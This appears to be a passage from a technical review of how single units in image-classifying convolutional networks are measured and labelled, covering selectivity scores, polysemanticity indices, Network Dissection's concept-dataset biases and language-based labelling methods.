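Precision is the share of a unit's top-activating images that belong to one class. If $T$ is the set of the $N$ images that activate the unit most, and $A$ is a class, then

$$\text{precision} = \max_A \frac{|T \cap A|}{N}$$

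Zhou and colleagues used a version of this with $N = 60$ and themes named by human workers instead of class labels.

Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, uses all the images. It compares the unit's mean response to class $A$, written $\mu_A$, with its mean response to everything else, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

$A$ is usually the class with the highest mean response. The score is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds only to $A$.

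Informedness treats the unit as a yes-or-no test. Choose a threshold, and count every image above it as a "yes". Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of images in $A$ that get a yes, and specificity is the share of all other images that get a no. Then

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Informedness is 1 for a unit that detects a class perfectly and 0 for a unit whose activation doesn't depend on the class. A unit's maximum informedness is its highest informedness over all classes and thresholds.

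A hypothetical unit shows how much these scores can differ. Suppose a dataset has 100 classes of 1,000 images each, and one class is teapots. The unit responds to 100 of the teapot images, perhaps those of shiny teapots seen from the side, with a strength of 50, and doesn't respond to the other 900. It also responds to ten images from each of the other 99 classes with a strength of 10.

The unit's top 60 images are all teapots, so its precision is 1. Its mean response is 5 to teapots and 0.1 to everything else, which gives a CCMAS of 4.9 / 5.1 = 0.96. But at any threshold above zero, it detects at most 100 of the 1,000 teapots. The best threshold is between 10 and 50, where recall is 0.10 and specificity is 1, so the maximum informedness is 0.10. Judged by precision or CCMAS, the unit looks like a teapot detector, even though it misses 90% of teapots.

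CCMAS can also understate selectivity. Gale and colleagues constructed a case in which a unit responds strongly to every class but slightly more to one. All its top images come from that class, so its precision is 1, yet its CCMAS is 0.06.

### Testing the reputed object detectors

Gale and colleagues applied these measures to AlexNet. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the responses of 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. Only the conv5 units are convolutional. The other two layers are fully connected, so their neurons combine information from the whole image and have no activation maps, but they extend the comparison closer to the output.

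| Layer | Mean CCMAS, best class | Mean CCMAS, second-best class | Precision of the most precise unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| fc6 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| fc7 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

(The precision figures in this table use the top 100 images.)

Both scores rise sharply after conv5, but a high CCMAS does not mean that a unit favours one class. The average unit scores almost as high for its second-best class as for its best. One fc7 neuron scores 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images is the orangutan, which makes up 14% of them.

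Gale and colleagues point out that CCMAS depends heavily on how often a unit is silent. When a unit outputs zero for most pictures, its mean output for pictures outside a given class is close to zero, so almost any class that sometimes activates the unit gets a high score. Part of the rise after conv5 could therefore come from units firing less often, even if their responses to different classes overlap as much as before.

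Fc6 neuron 1199 looks like a detector for Monarch butterflies by some measures but not others. Its CCMAS is 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 images show Monarchs. But the dataset has 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images has a hit rate of 5%. The neuron does not respond to 72 of the Monarchs. Its informedness peaks at 0.82, at a threshold that most Monarchs exceed, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above that threshold show something else.

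They call this last figure a false-alarm rate, which is misleading because their own methods section defines that rate as the share of non-butterfly images that exceed the threshold. Informedness is recall minus that share. Recall is at most 94%, since 72 butterflies get no response, so an informedness of 0.82 means that at most 12% of the non-butterfly images exceed the threshold. But there are about 720,000 of these images, so 12% would be about 86,000 false alarms, compared with fewer than 1,200 hits.

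As with the airplane unit in VGG-16, false alarms outnumber hits partly because the class is rare. If half the pictures showed Monarchs, at least 88% of the pictures above the same threshold would show one. Rarity does not affect the hit rate in this way, and the hit rate remains low at any threshold strict enough to exclude other classes. For the best neuron in the study, only 8% of Monarch pictures produced a stronger response than every picture without one.

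The researchers next examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). They used 100 images from each ImageNet class, including 300 images of three types of bus. For each network, the table shows the unit with the highest IoU for buses. Any response above zero counts as a "yes" in the hit and false-alarm rates.

| Network and training set | Unit | IoU | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Buses in top 100 |
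|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places365 | conv5_3, unit 191 | 0.15 | 99% | 64% | 45 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | mixed4e, unit 824 | 0.17 | 100% | 91% | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | mixed4e, unit 494 | 0.11 | 99% | 82% | 0 |

Across the three networks, 49 units had passed Network Dissection's test for buses. For the best of these units, 58 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly showed buses, so none reached the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required. In the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, 12 of the 25 supposed bus detectors had two or fewer bus images in their top 100. Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

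The comparison somewhat understates the units' selectivity. A threshold of zero is very low and counts weak responses, which can have little effect on the next layer. Each ImageNet picture also has only one label, so a response to a bus behind a traffic light would count as a false alarm if the label is "traffic light". And 45 buses in the top 100 is far more than chance, since a random hundred images would contain fewer than one on average. The evidence that unit 494 detects buses is weaker. It matches the outlines of buses well enough to pass the IoU test, but none of its strongest responses in this dataset is to a picture labelled as a bus.

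Human judgements of synthesised images gave equally low estimates for conv5. Gale and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and asked volunteers whether each set had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of volunteers said yes for 4% of units in conv5, 3% in fc6 and 59% in the output layer. The instructions said to answer "no" if the common element was a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that responded selectively to a texture would not have counted.

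Viewers agreed that conv5 unit 183 responded to dogs, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but its mean response was highest for the class "monitor".

### Whether a detector has to be a good classifier

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that a unit might reasonably qualify if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The second condition is very hard to meet when the object is rare, for the same reason that the Monarch neuron looked poor.

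Bau and colleagues found an airplane unit in VGG-16 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, and presented it as evidence that an object detector had emerged. Gale and colleagues found a higher informedness in their Monarch neuron but denied that it was an object detector. The two groups disagree more about the standard for calling a unit an object detector than about what such units do.

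A unit can also help a network to recognise an object even if it is not a good test for that object on its own. Suppose that ten units each fire on 60% of buses and 20% of other pictures, an informedness of 0.40, and that their errors are independent. If a unit in the next layer fires when at least five of the ten do, it will fire on 83% of buses and 3% of other pictures, an informedness of 0.80. Combining real units would give a smaller gain, because their errors are not independent.

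Earlier tests of single units fit this account. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) tested conv5 units as detectors for the object classes of the PASCAL dataset. For most classes, precision dropped sharply even at modest recall. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) tested units as detectors for parts of objects. The best single unit for each part in AlexNet's last convolutional layer reached a mean average precision of only 6.1 out of 100. Well-chosen combinations of units always did at least as well as the best single unit, and their advantage was larger in deeper layers.

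Removing units gives more direct evidence that they contribute to classification. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removing the five most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Gale and colleagues accept that such units respond to features more common in certain classes, but think "object detector" is too strong a term for them.

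A network may not need class-selective units. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a training penalty that discouraged units from favouring one class. Their selectivity index has the same form as CCMAS. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small pictures in 200 categories, the penalty cut the average index from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. Rewarding class selectivity instead lowered accuracy. They also found that the network had not simply moved its class selectivity from single units to combinations of them.

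A unit with some information about many classes gets a low score on this index. A low score therefore doesn't show that a unit is useless, or that it responds to several unrelated patterns. For example, a wheel detector carries information about cars, buses, bicycles and trains, so it would score lower than a detector for one model of car.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed units from each of the four stages of a ResNet-50, either at random or starting with the most class-selective. Removing random units did more damage in the first three stages, but removing class-selective units did more in the last, as one would expect so close to the output that classifies the image. Tests based on object classes therefore suit the last stage much better than the earlier ones, where the network relies on other kinds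 of information.

### Class and colour selectivity from layer to layer

Most of the tests by Gale and colleagues cover only the top of a network. Two other studies applied class-based scores to every convolutional layer, and both found that class selectivity rises with depth.

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*, studied VGG-M, which has 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 units in its five convolutional layers. They took each unit's $N = 100$ top-activating image crops and gave each crop a weight $w$ according to how strongly it activated the unit. The relative frequency of class $c$ is its share of the total weight:

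$$f_c = \frac{\sum_{j \in c} w_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} w_l}$$

They then found $M$, the smallest number of classes whose frequencies add up to a chosen share of the total, and defined the class selectivity index as

$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

In the reported experiments that share was 100%, so $M$ is the number of different classes among the top 100 crops. The index is 1 if all the crops come from one class and 0 if each crop comes from a different class.

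No units in the early layers were class-selective. In conv3, about 5% were fairly selective. In conv5, more than half scored above 0.6, which means their top crops came from 40 classes or fewer. For 20% of conv5 units, the top crops came from fewer than 20 classes.

Rafegas and colleagues measured colour selectivity on the same units. They averaged each unit's top crops into one picture and found the main direction in which its colours vary. The index is the angle between that direction and the black-to-white axis, divided by 90 degrees. If a unit responds to a shape in any colour, the colours cancel out in the average, the picture is greyish and the index is low. By this measure, 40% of the units in conv1, 30% in conv2 and about 20% in the deeper layers were colour-selective.

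The opposite trends come entirely from what the researchers chose to measure, because the units and the images are the same in both cases. Each index measures only one kind of selectivity, so a unit that responds only to horizontal edges has a low colour index, and a unit that responds only to red has a low class index.

In *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sadeghi (2018) described the class-based trend in terms closer to polysemanticity. For each unit in VGG-16, she counted how many of the top 100 images came from each ImageNet class. She then divided the flatness of these counts, which is high if they are spread evenly over many classes, by their sparsity, which is high if a few classes dominate. She called this ratio the unit's multi-faceted degree.

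Units in lower layers had higher degrees than those in higher layers. The proportion of single-faceted units grew with depth, and the proportion of multi-faceted units declined. Olah and colleagues on the Circuits team reported the reverse trend for polysemantic units in InceptionV1. But Sadeghi defined a multi-faceted unit as one that responds to images from a range of classes, whereas the Circuits team looked for unrelated visual patterns.

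In one of her examples, unit 16 in the first layer has a normalised multi-faceted degree of 0.97, close to the maximum. But units in that layer receive input from only 3 by 3 pixels, an area too small for them to respond selectively to one object class, however consistent the pattern that activates them.

### Why an edge unit looks mixed when judged by object class

A unit that responds only to vertical edges will fire on door frames, tree trunks, table legs and the sides of buildings, so its top images come from many classes. The spread of classes shows where the pattern occurs, but not whether the unit responds to one pattern or several.

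The index of Rafegas and colleagues can quantify this for three hypothetical units. The first detects edges and draws its top 100 images evenly from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the images come from about 95 classes on average. The second responds only to dogs' faces and draws evenly on a hundred breeds. The third responds to two unrelated things, Persian cats and sports cars, each of which is a single class.

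| Invented unit | Different classes in its top 100 images | Class selectivity index |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical edges | about 95 | 0.05 |
| Dogs' faces of any breed | about 63 | 0.37 |
| Persian cats and sports cars | 2 | 0.99 |

The only polysemantic unit of the three has by far the highest score. The dog unit scores low because ImageNet splits dogs into many classes, so the problem extends beyond early layers. CCMAS and the index of Leavitt and Morcos have the same weakness. A unit that responds equally to two of a thousand classes, and to nothing else, scores 0.998 on both.

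These class-based scores would rise with depth even if every unit in a network responded to exactly one pattern, because patterns become more complex towards the output and complex patterns occur in fewer classes. The results for VGG-M and VGG-16 are good evidence that later units respond to higher-level concepts, which few people dispute, but they are not evidence that early units respond to a greater mix of patterns than later ones.

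To compare layers fairly, researchers would have to test each unit on variations of the pattern it detects. For an edge unit, they would change the angle of the edge and measure how quickly the response falls. Leavitt and Morcos contrast their own results for class selectivity with a 2018 study by Ukita, in which orientation-selective units mattered more to accuracy than units with little preference for any angle. But an orientation score is of little use for describing a dog detector, so it can't rank early units against late ones either.

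### The Polysemanticity Index

A better approach might be to look for separate groups among a unit's top-activating images, whatever those images show. Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried this in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. Results from their index, PSI, are the main quantitative evidence that mixing increases between two layers of a convolutional network.

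For each unit, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most. They used CLIP, a model that links images to text, to turn each patch into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Patches with similar content get similar embeddings. They then grouped the embeddings into two to five clusters and computed three scores.

The separability score, $S$, measures how distinct the clusters are. If $a_i$ is the average distance from patch $i$ to the others in its own cluster, and $b_i$ is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, then the patch's silhouette is

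$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

$S$ is the average silhouette over all patches, for the number of clusters that makes it highest.

The label score, $Q$, measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images. It is the normalised mutual information between the cluster assignments $l$ and the labels $y$,

$$Q = \frac{2\,I(y;l)}{H(y) + H(l)}$$

where $I$ is the information that one gives about the other and $H$ is the variability of each. It is 1 if knowing the cluster tells you the class and the reverse, and 0 if they are unrelated.

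The naming score, $D$, measures how clearly CLIP matches each cluster to a single name. Gupta and Kumar compared each cluster's average embedding with 1,602 short text prompts and took the difference in similarity between the best and second-best matches. $D$ is the average of this difference over the clusters.

Each score can be above zero by chance, so the researchers compared it with 20 values from randomised data. They expressed the difference in standard deviations, $z$, and converted it to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$. The index is the product of the three results:

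$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sigma(z_S)\,\sigma(z_Q)\,\sigma(z_D)$$

A unit at chance level on all three scores has a PSI of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Because the scores are multiplied, a unit has a high PSI only if all three are high.

Gupta and Kumar applied the index to the last two stages of a ResNet-50, using Tiny ImageNet images. Units in layer4 scored much higher than units in layer3, and the median layer4 unit scored higher than three-quarters of layer3 units. In layer4, the top patches of unit 1680 split into column-like structures (54%) and foliage (46%), while unit 1721 responded consistently to dogs' faces and scored lower.

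Ranadive and colleagues found that class selectivity was also highest in this last stage, after it had fallen back in the earlier stages during training. The two results are compatible because a unit that responds to two unrelated classes, as unit 1660 does to digital clocks and cauliflowers, counts as both highly class-selective and polysemantic.

### How far the index supports a depth trend

Gupta and Kumar compared only layer3 and layer4, the last two of the network's four stages. The view that early layers are clean mostly concerns edges, curves and simple textures, and they did not score the layers that detect these features. A rise in mixing from layer3 to layer4 fits a steady increase from the input, but it fits equally well with mixing that is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again at the end.

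The label score is the most obvious source of bias, because object classes fit later units better than earlier ones. If a unit mixes clocks with cauliflowers, its two clusters match two labels almost perfectly. But the clusters of a unit that mixes stripes with fur will each contain many classes, so $Q$ will be close to chance even if the two textures are as unrelated as clocks and cauliflowers.

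Gupta and Kumar's descriptions of the highest-scoring units fit this concern. Those in layer3 tend to respond to textures and simple patterns such as fur, stripes and latticework, while those in layer4 tend to respond to dogs' faces, car wheels and birds' wings. The difference in PSI may partly reflect this difference in concept level.

But the label score can't be the whole explanation if the other two scores are sound. The researchers measured how well each score separates real units from randomised data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

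| Score | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|
| Separability ($S$) | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Class labels ($Q$) | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| Naming ($D$) | 0.820 | 0.874 |
| PSI | 0.940 | 0.987 |

All three are higher in layer4. (The text of the paper gives 0.599 for PSI in layer4, which conflicts with the table's 0.987 and is presumably an error.)

Separability should be the least biased of the three, because it uses no labels or names. But its comparison with randomised data can't work as described. To create data without clusters, Gupta and Kumar say they applied a random rotation $R$ to all of a unit's embeddings. A rotation leaves the similarity between any two embeddings unchanged:

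$$(Rz_i)\cdot(Rz_j) = z_i^{\top}R^{\top}R\,z_j = z_i \cdot z_j$$

The silhouette depends only on distances, which rotation preserves, so the rotated data must have the same clusters and the same $S$, apart from differences caused by the clustering program's random starting points. Every unit would then score about 0.5, and $S$ could not separate real units from randomised ones, let alone perfectly.

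The program they ran therefore probably did something else. For example, it may have rotated each patch's embedding separately, which would have scattered the patches in all directions and destroyed any clusters. Almost any set of real photographs has more structure than that, which would explain the near-perfect separation. A high score would then show only that a unit's top patches are not random, which is also true of a unit that responds only to dogs' faces.

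The formula for the naming score, $D$, never compares one cluster with another, although Gupta and Kumar describe the score as a measure of how distinct the clusters are. The clustering always produces at least two groups, even for a perfectly pure unit. If a dog unit's patches split into dogs facing left and dogs facing right, and CLIP confidently names both clusters "dog", $D$ will be high.

The gap between the best two prompts is also an odd measure of how clear a name is. The 1,602 prompts are 267 class names and general concepts, each written in six ways. The best match and the runner-up may therefore be two phrasings of the same word, which would make the gap small for reasons unrelated to the unit.

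Scores for individual units are also unstable. Ranking units using 10 patches each gave an order that correlated at about 0.21 with the ranking from 50 patches, and using 40 patches raised the correlation to only 0.42. Replacing CLIP's text encoder, which turns prompts into embeddings, gave naming scores that correlated at about 0.21 with the originals. A unit that ranks as a clean detector in one ranking could easily be among the more mixed units in another.

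This instability alone does not undermine the comparison between stages, because random errors in the scores of 1,024 units in layer3 and 2,048 in layer4 would largely cancel out in the averages. Similarly, a weak effect of depth on single units became clear when Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over millions of them. A bias towards later layers would not cancel out, and $Q$ and $D$ probably both have one, since both give higher scores to patterns that have class labels or common names.

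Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the clusters reflect what activates a unit. In ten high-scoring units from layer4, they replaced the patch that activated the unit most with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the unit's typical range. A patch from an unrelated unit lowered it, and so did one from the unit's other cluster. The last result is surprising for a polysemantic unit, because both clusters consist of patches that activate it unusually strongly. A patch's surroundings may matter, so that foliage, for example, activates the unit less when it is pasted into a picture of columns. But the result is weaker evidence of two independent triggers than if patches from both clusters had raised the activation. The test also left out layer3, so it can't show whether units there behave differently.

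### Measures that could avoid these problems

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a simpler score that does compare a unit's clusters with each other. They embed the unit's top-activating images with a model such as CLIP, after cropping away the parts that contributed little to its response, and divide them into two groups. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the sums of the embeddings in each group, the score is

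$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos(v_1, v_2)$$

For a unit that responds only to dogs' faces, the two groups point in nearly the same direction and the score is close to 0. The score is higher for a unit that responds to both cats and cars, because its groups point in different directions. The formula needs no class labels or list of names, so it avoids the most obvious biases in $Q$ and $D$.

Dreyer and colleagues checked their scores for clarity, similarity and polysemanticity against human judgements in studies with more than 218 people and found correlations above 0.74. They then compared different networks at the penultimate layer. Narrow networks such as ResNet-18 had more polysemantic units than wider ones, which fits the superposition hypothesis. Because the comparison used one layer from each network, it can't show how polysemanticity changes with depth within a network.

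The score still depends on the embedding model. A model trained on captioned photographs may separate cats from cars more sharply than it separates two kinds of brightness gradient, in which case the score would understate mixing in early layers. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither concept labels nor an embedding model. Its experiments cover sparse autoencoders trained on DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, so this score has yet to be tried on the successive layers of a convolutional classifier.

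## How the concept dataset biases comparisons between layers

A method that matches units to named concepts can only assign concepts from its list. Broden, the list behind most published counts of matched units per layer, suits late layers better than early ones, so later units will seem easier to name even if they are no more selective. Human ratings of Broden's labels give a rough measure of this effect.

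### What Broden has names for

Broden has 584 objects, 468 scenes and 234 parts, but only 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Objects, scenes and parts make up 93% of the classes. No class stands for a curve or for an edge at a certain angle, although many of the units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 respond to such patterns. The nearest labels are textures such as "lined" and "banded", which describe a whole surface covered in lines.

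The bias matters most when researchers score a layer by the number of different concepts it detects. A layer can score at most 90 concepts for colours, textures and materials combined, however many small patterns its units distinguish. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b would add to the count only if their responses happened to overlap with regions labelled as something else.

The length of the object list overstates the advantage it gives late layers, however, because many of Broden's concepts go unused. Freiesleben points out that only about a quarter of them match any unit even in ResNet, the network with the most matches, where up to 37 units share the label "airplane". Late layers also contain units that Broden can't name. Zhou and colleagues' examples are a unit for the corner of a room, which has no label, and a unit for the leg of a wooden stool, which would overlap too little with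 "chair" to count as a match. Counting labels therefore can't show how much Broden undercounts each layer, and people have to check the labels to find out.

### How often people accepted the labels

Bau and colleagues ran such a check on the AlexNet trained on Places205, using only units with a human-written description that raters had accepted. New raters saw either that description or the Network Dissection label, without knowing which, and judged whether it fitted most of the unit's top image patches.

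| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units people could interpret | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 45 | 20 | 29 | 23 | 20 |

Network Dissection's labels and the human descriptions cover the same units, so the gap between their acceptance rates estimates how much Network Dissection loses through its list of concepts and its way of matching them to units. From conv1 to conv5, acceptance of the labels rises by 34 points and acceptance of the human descriptions by only 9. The narrowing gap accounts for the other 25 points, about three-quarters of the rise in label acceptance.

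Almost all of that narrowing happens between conv1 and conv2. From conv2 to conv5, acceptance rises by 15 points for both kinds of phrase, so a mismatch between Broden and the earlier layers explains none of that rise. The 37% for conv1 comes from 57 units and could easily be off by 10 points, but the gap at conv1 would still be the largest of the five layers.

These percentages leave out the units that people could not interpret, which are more common in early layers. If those units count as failures, Network Dissection has an acceptable label for 22% of all units in conv1 and 54% in conv5, while people have one for 49% and 69%. The gap then shrinks by 12 points, from 27 to 15, which accounts for a little over a third of Network Dissection's 32-point improvement. This second calculation is the better guide to the share of a layer that has a usable name. Broden does not explain the remaining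 20 points, though some of them may still come from language, since people also struggle to describe small textures.

Zhou and colleagues later split the ratings by the kind of concept that the human description named.

| Kind of unit | Human, conv1 | Network Dissection, conv1 | Human, conv5 | Network Dissection, conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92% | 44% | 100% | 67% |
| Texture | 68% | 26% | 96% | 39% |
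| Object | 50% | 0% | 90% | 75% |

Network Dissection labels texture units poorly in both conv1 and conv5. In conv5, people's descriptions of texture units were accepted more than twice as often as the method's labels. The layer's average acceptance rate is still high because only 23 of its 194 interpretable units detect textures, while 114 detect objects. If conv5 had conv1's mix of colour, texture and object units, its acceptance rate would be about 58% instead of 71%. So part of the improvement with depth occurs because deeper layers have more of the kinds of units that the method labels well.

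The poor result for colours in conv1 is harder to explain, since Broden includes the labels "red" and "blue". Some of these units may respond to a contrast between two colours, which no single colour name describes. The scoring formula also makes it hard for any common colour to be the best match.

### Why a common colour cannot score well

Network Dissection's pass mark of 0.04 is out of reach for any concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, and a more general formula gives the limit for concepts of any size. Suppose that a unit's mask covers a fraction $m$ of the pixels and a concept covers a fraction $p$. Their overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the area they cover together can't be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

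$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(m,p)}{\max(m,p)}$$

The table gives the limit for Network Dissection's masks, for which $m$ is about 0.005.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 9.1% (the average for eleven colours) | 0.055 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.02 |

A unit that fires only on grey would fail in a dataset where a quarter of all pixels are grey. Its mask contains only the strongest 0.5% of responses, so even though every pixel in the mask is grey, the formula counts all the other grey pixels as misses and gives the unit a score of 0.02. However, a unit for an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels can pass with 92% of its mask in the wrong place.

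The limit applies in full to colours because almost every image in Broden has colour labels. It affects textures less because each of the 47 textures fills about 2% of the images that count towards its score. A unit active on only 0.5% of the pixels in those images could still score 0.24, and a real texture detector is probably active on more of them.

A unit that detects a colour can therefore get a less accurate label, because a texture or object that happens to overlap with the unit's mask may easily have a higher IoU than the colour does. This would help to explain why raters rejected more than half of the labels for colour units in conv1.

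The 12.5% figure is approximate because the method sets the threshold on the coarse activation map and then enlarges the map. Interpolation widens strong peaks and shrinks weak ones, so the final mask may cover somewhat more or less than 0.5% of the pixels. If it covered 0.7%, a colour could cover up to 17.5% of the dataset before a match became impossible.

A very rare concept, one that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels, can't reach 0.04 either if the unit's whole mask lies in images that count towards the score. An object that appears in ten images, the minimum for inclusion in Broden, and fills a tenth of each one covers less than 0.002%. This probably helps explain why so many concepts match no unit, and the rarest objects therefore give late layers little advantage. The scoring most favors objects of moderate size and frequency.

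Zhou and colleagues varied the activation threshold in conv5, and the results matched the formula's prediction. When they included up to the top 4% of each unit's activations instead of the top 0.5%, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. Two units match paintings and horses at the strict threshold, but both match the colour brown best at looser ones. For a colour that covers 12.5% of the pixels, a mask that covers 4% could reach an IoU of 0.32, eight times the limit at the strict threshold.

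The strict threshold was chosen to find the specific concepts that activate a unit most strongly, which is a sensible aim in conv5. But it also shifts labels from colours to objects in every layer, so the share of a layer's units that count as object detectors depends partly on the threshold.

### Early units with object labels

A unit still has a best match when the dataset has no label for the pattern it detects, and that match can be misleading. In InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, Network Dissection weakly matched many apparent curve, boundary and eye detectors to other concepts, often objects. Unit 372's best match was "cat", but the unit seemed to the Circuits team to respond to whiskers pointing left.

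For a unit that detects thin lines fanning out to one side, such as whiskers, "cat" is a reasonable label by the method's criterion, because whiskers are mostly found on cats and much of the unit's mask will fall on cat pixels. But it is a poor description of the unit, which can detect these lines without recognising an animal.

AlexNet has a similar case in conv4 of the version trained on Places, where people described one unit as detecting horizontal lines, while Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". For another unit in the same layer, people chose "windows" and the method chose "chequered". Here the human label may be too specific instead, because windows often form a chequered pattern.

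If the dataset has no label that fits an early unit, the unit may match nothing, which makes the total number of nameable units appear to rise too steeply with depth. If the unit is instead miscounted as an object detector, the rise in object detectors looks too shallow. The evidence that object detectors become more common with depth is therefore stronger than the evidence that nameable units overall do.

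### Combining labels with logic

In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended Network Dissection to combinations of concepts joined by AND, OR and AND NOT. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, give the example of a unit that matches ((cat AND white) OR dog). A search program builds such formulas step by step, keeps the most promising ones, and returns the formula whose mask has the highest IoU with the unit's mask.

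Allowing formulas as labels partly solves the problem that a single label hides a second trigger. For the invented unit that responds to both lamps and waterfalls, "lamp" alone scores 0.059. If lamps and waterfalls never overlap, "lamp OR waterfall" and the unit's mask share 95,000 of the 1,205,000 pixels they cover together, which gives a score of 0.079. The formula becomes the label because it scores higher, and readers can see from it that the unit is mixed.

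Combining concepts into formulas does much less for early layers, because the formulas still use the same basic concepts. A unit that responds to horizontal lines might get the label "crosswalk OR blinds OR staircase", which reads like a mixture of three objects although the unit responds to one pattern. Counting the ORs in each layer's formulas would therefore exaggerate mixing near the input, much as class-based scores do. An exhaustive search also includes all the one-concept labels, so it can never give a unit a lower score than those labels alone would. More units will pass the score threshold in every layer, whether or not their labels make sense.

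Compositional formulas also match human descriptions poorly. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) compared labels for four networks with human descriptions, using a measure of similarity in meaning. The formulas scored between 0.01 and 0.03, and single labels from Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. The comparison was not quite fair, because the version of Network Dissection used had a larger vocabulary. A measure designed for ordinary sentences may also penalise formulas for their form.

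La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the fixed list of concepts with any set of words the user types in. A segmentation model (a network that outlines things in images) then assigns each pixel the word that fits it best. Separate sets can cover objects, colours or shapes, so the user could include "curve" and "edge". However, the model may not be able to outline these, because segmentation models learn to mark regions such as a cat or a patch of sky, whereas an edge is the border between two regions.

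Their main experiment covered 512 units from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, so it does not compare layers, but it shows how much IoU depends on which activations the method includes. They split each unit's responses into five ranges and found a formula for each range. With human-made masks, the average IoU fell from 0.219 for the weakest range to 0.070 for the strongest. The strongest range probably covers far fewer pixels, which would limit its overlap with any large concept.

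### Descriptions in ordinary language

Other methods replace the list with free text. Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven networks, with three people describing each unit, and trained a program called MILAN to write similar ones. For a new unit, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked, and looks for the description $d$ that maximises

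$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of marked images. The first term rewards a description that people would be likely to give for these images. The second, weighted by $\lambda = 0.2$, penalises one that they would give for almost any unit, such as "objects". One of the resulting labels is "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which comes much closer to an edge detector than anything in Broden.

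Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe every unit in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Descriptions with many adjectives were most common in early layers, those with many prepositions (which suggest a spatial relation) in middle layers, and those that combined words with very different meanings in late layers. For example, one of the networks they studied had a unit for dogs' faces and cupcakes.

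The last of these results supports the view that late units are more mixed, and it does not depend on Broden. But it is based on the distance between words, so an early unit that mixed brightness gradients with colour contrast would hardly stand out. MILAN can also miss mixing in late layers. For example, its description of the unit for dogs' faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

The human descriptions behind MILAN are a noisy standard. Bai, Iyer and colleagues found in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) that labelling every unit "depictions" agreed with those descriptions better than any method they tested. This casts doubt on comparisons that use text similarity alone, including those that gave compositional labels low scores. Asking people directly whether a label fits is safer.

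#### CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes a method that labels each unit with one of the 20,000 most common English words. The method uses CLIP to measure how well each word fits each image in a large collection, and records the unit's average activation on each image. It then chooses the word that best fits the images with the highest activations, relative to how well that word fits the top images of other units in the layer. It needs no outlines or labelled images, but it ignores where in the image the unit responds.

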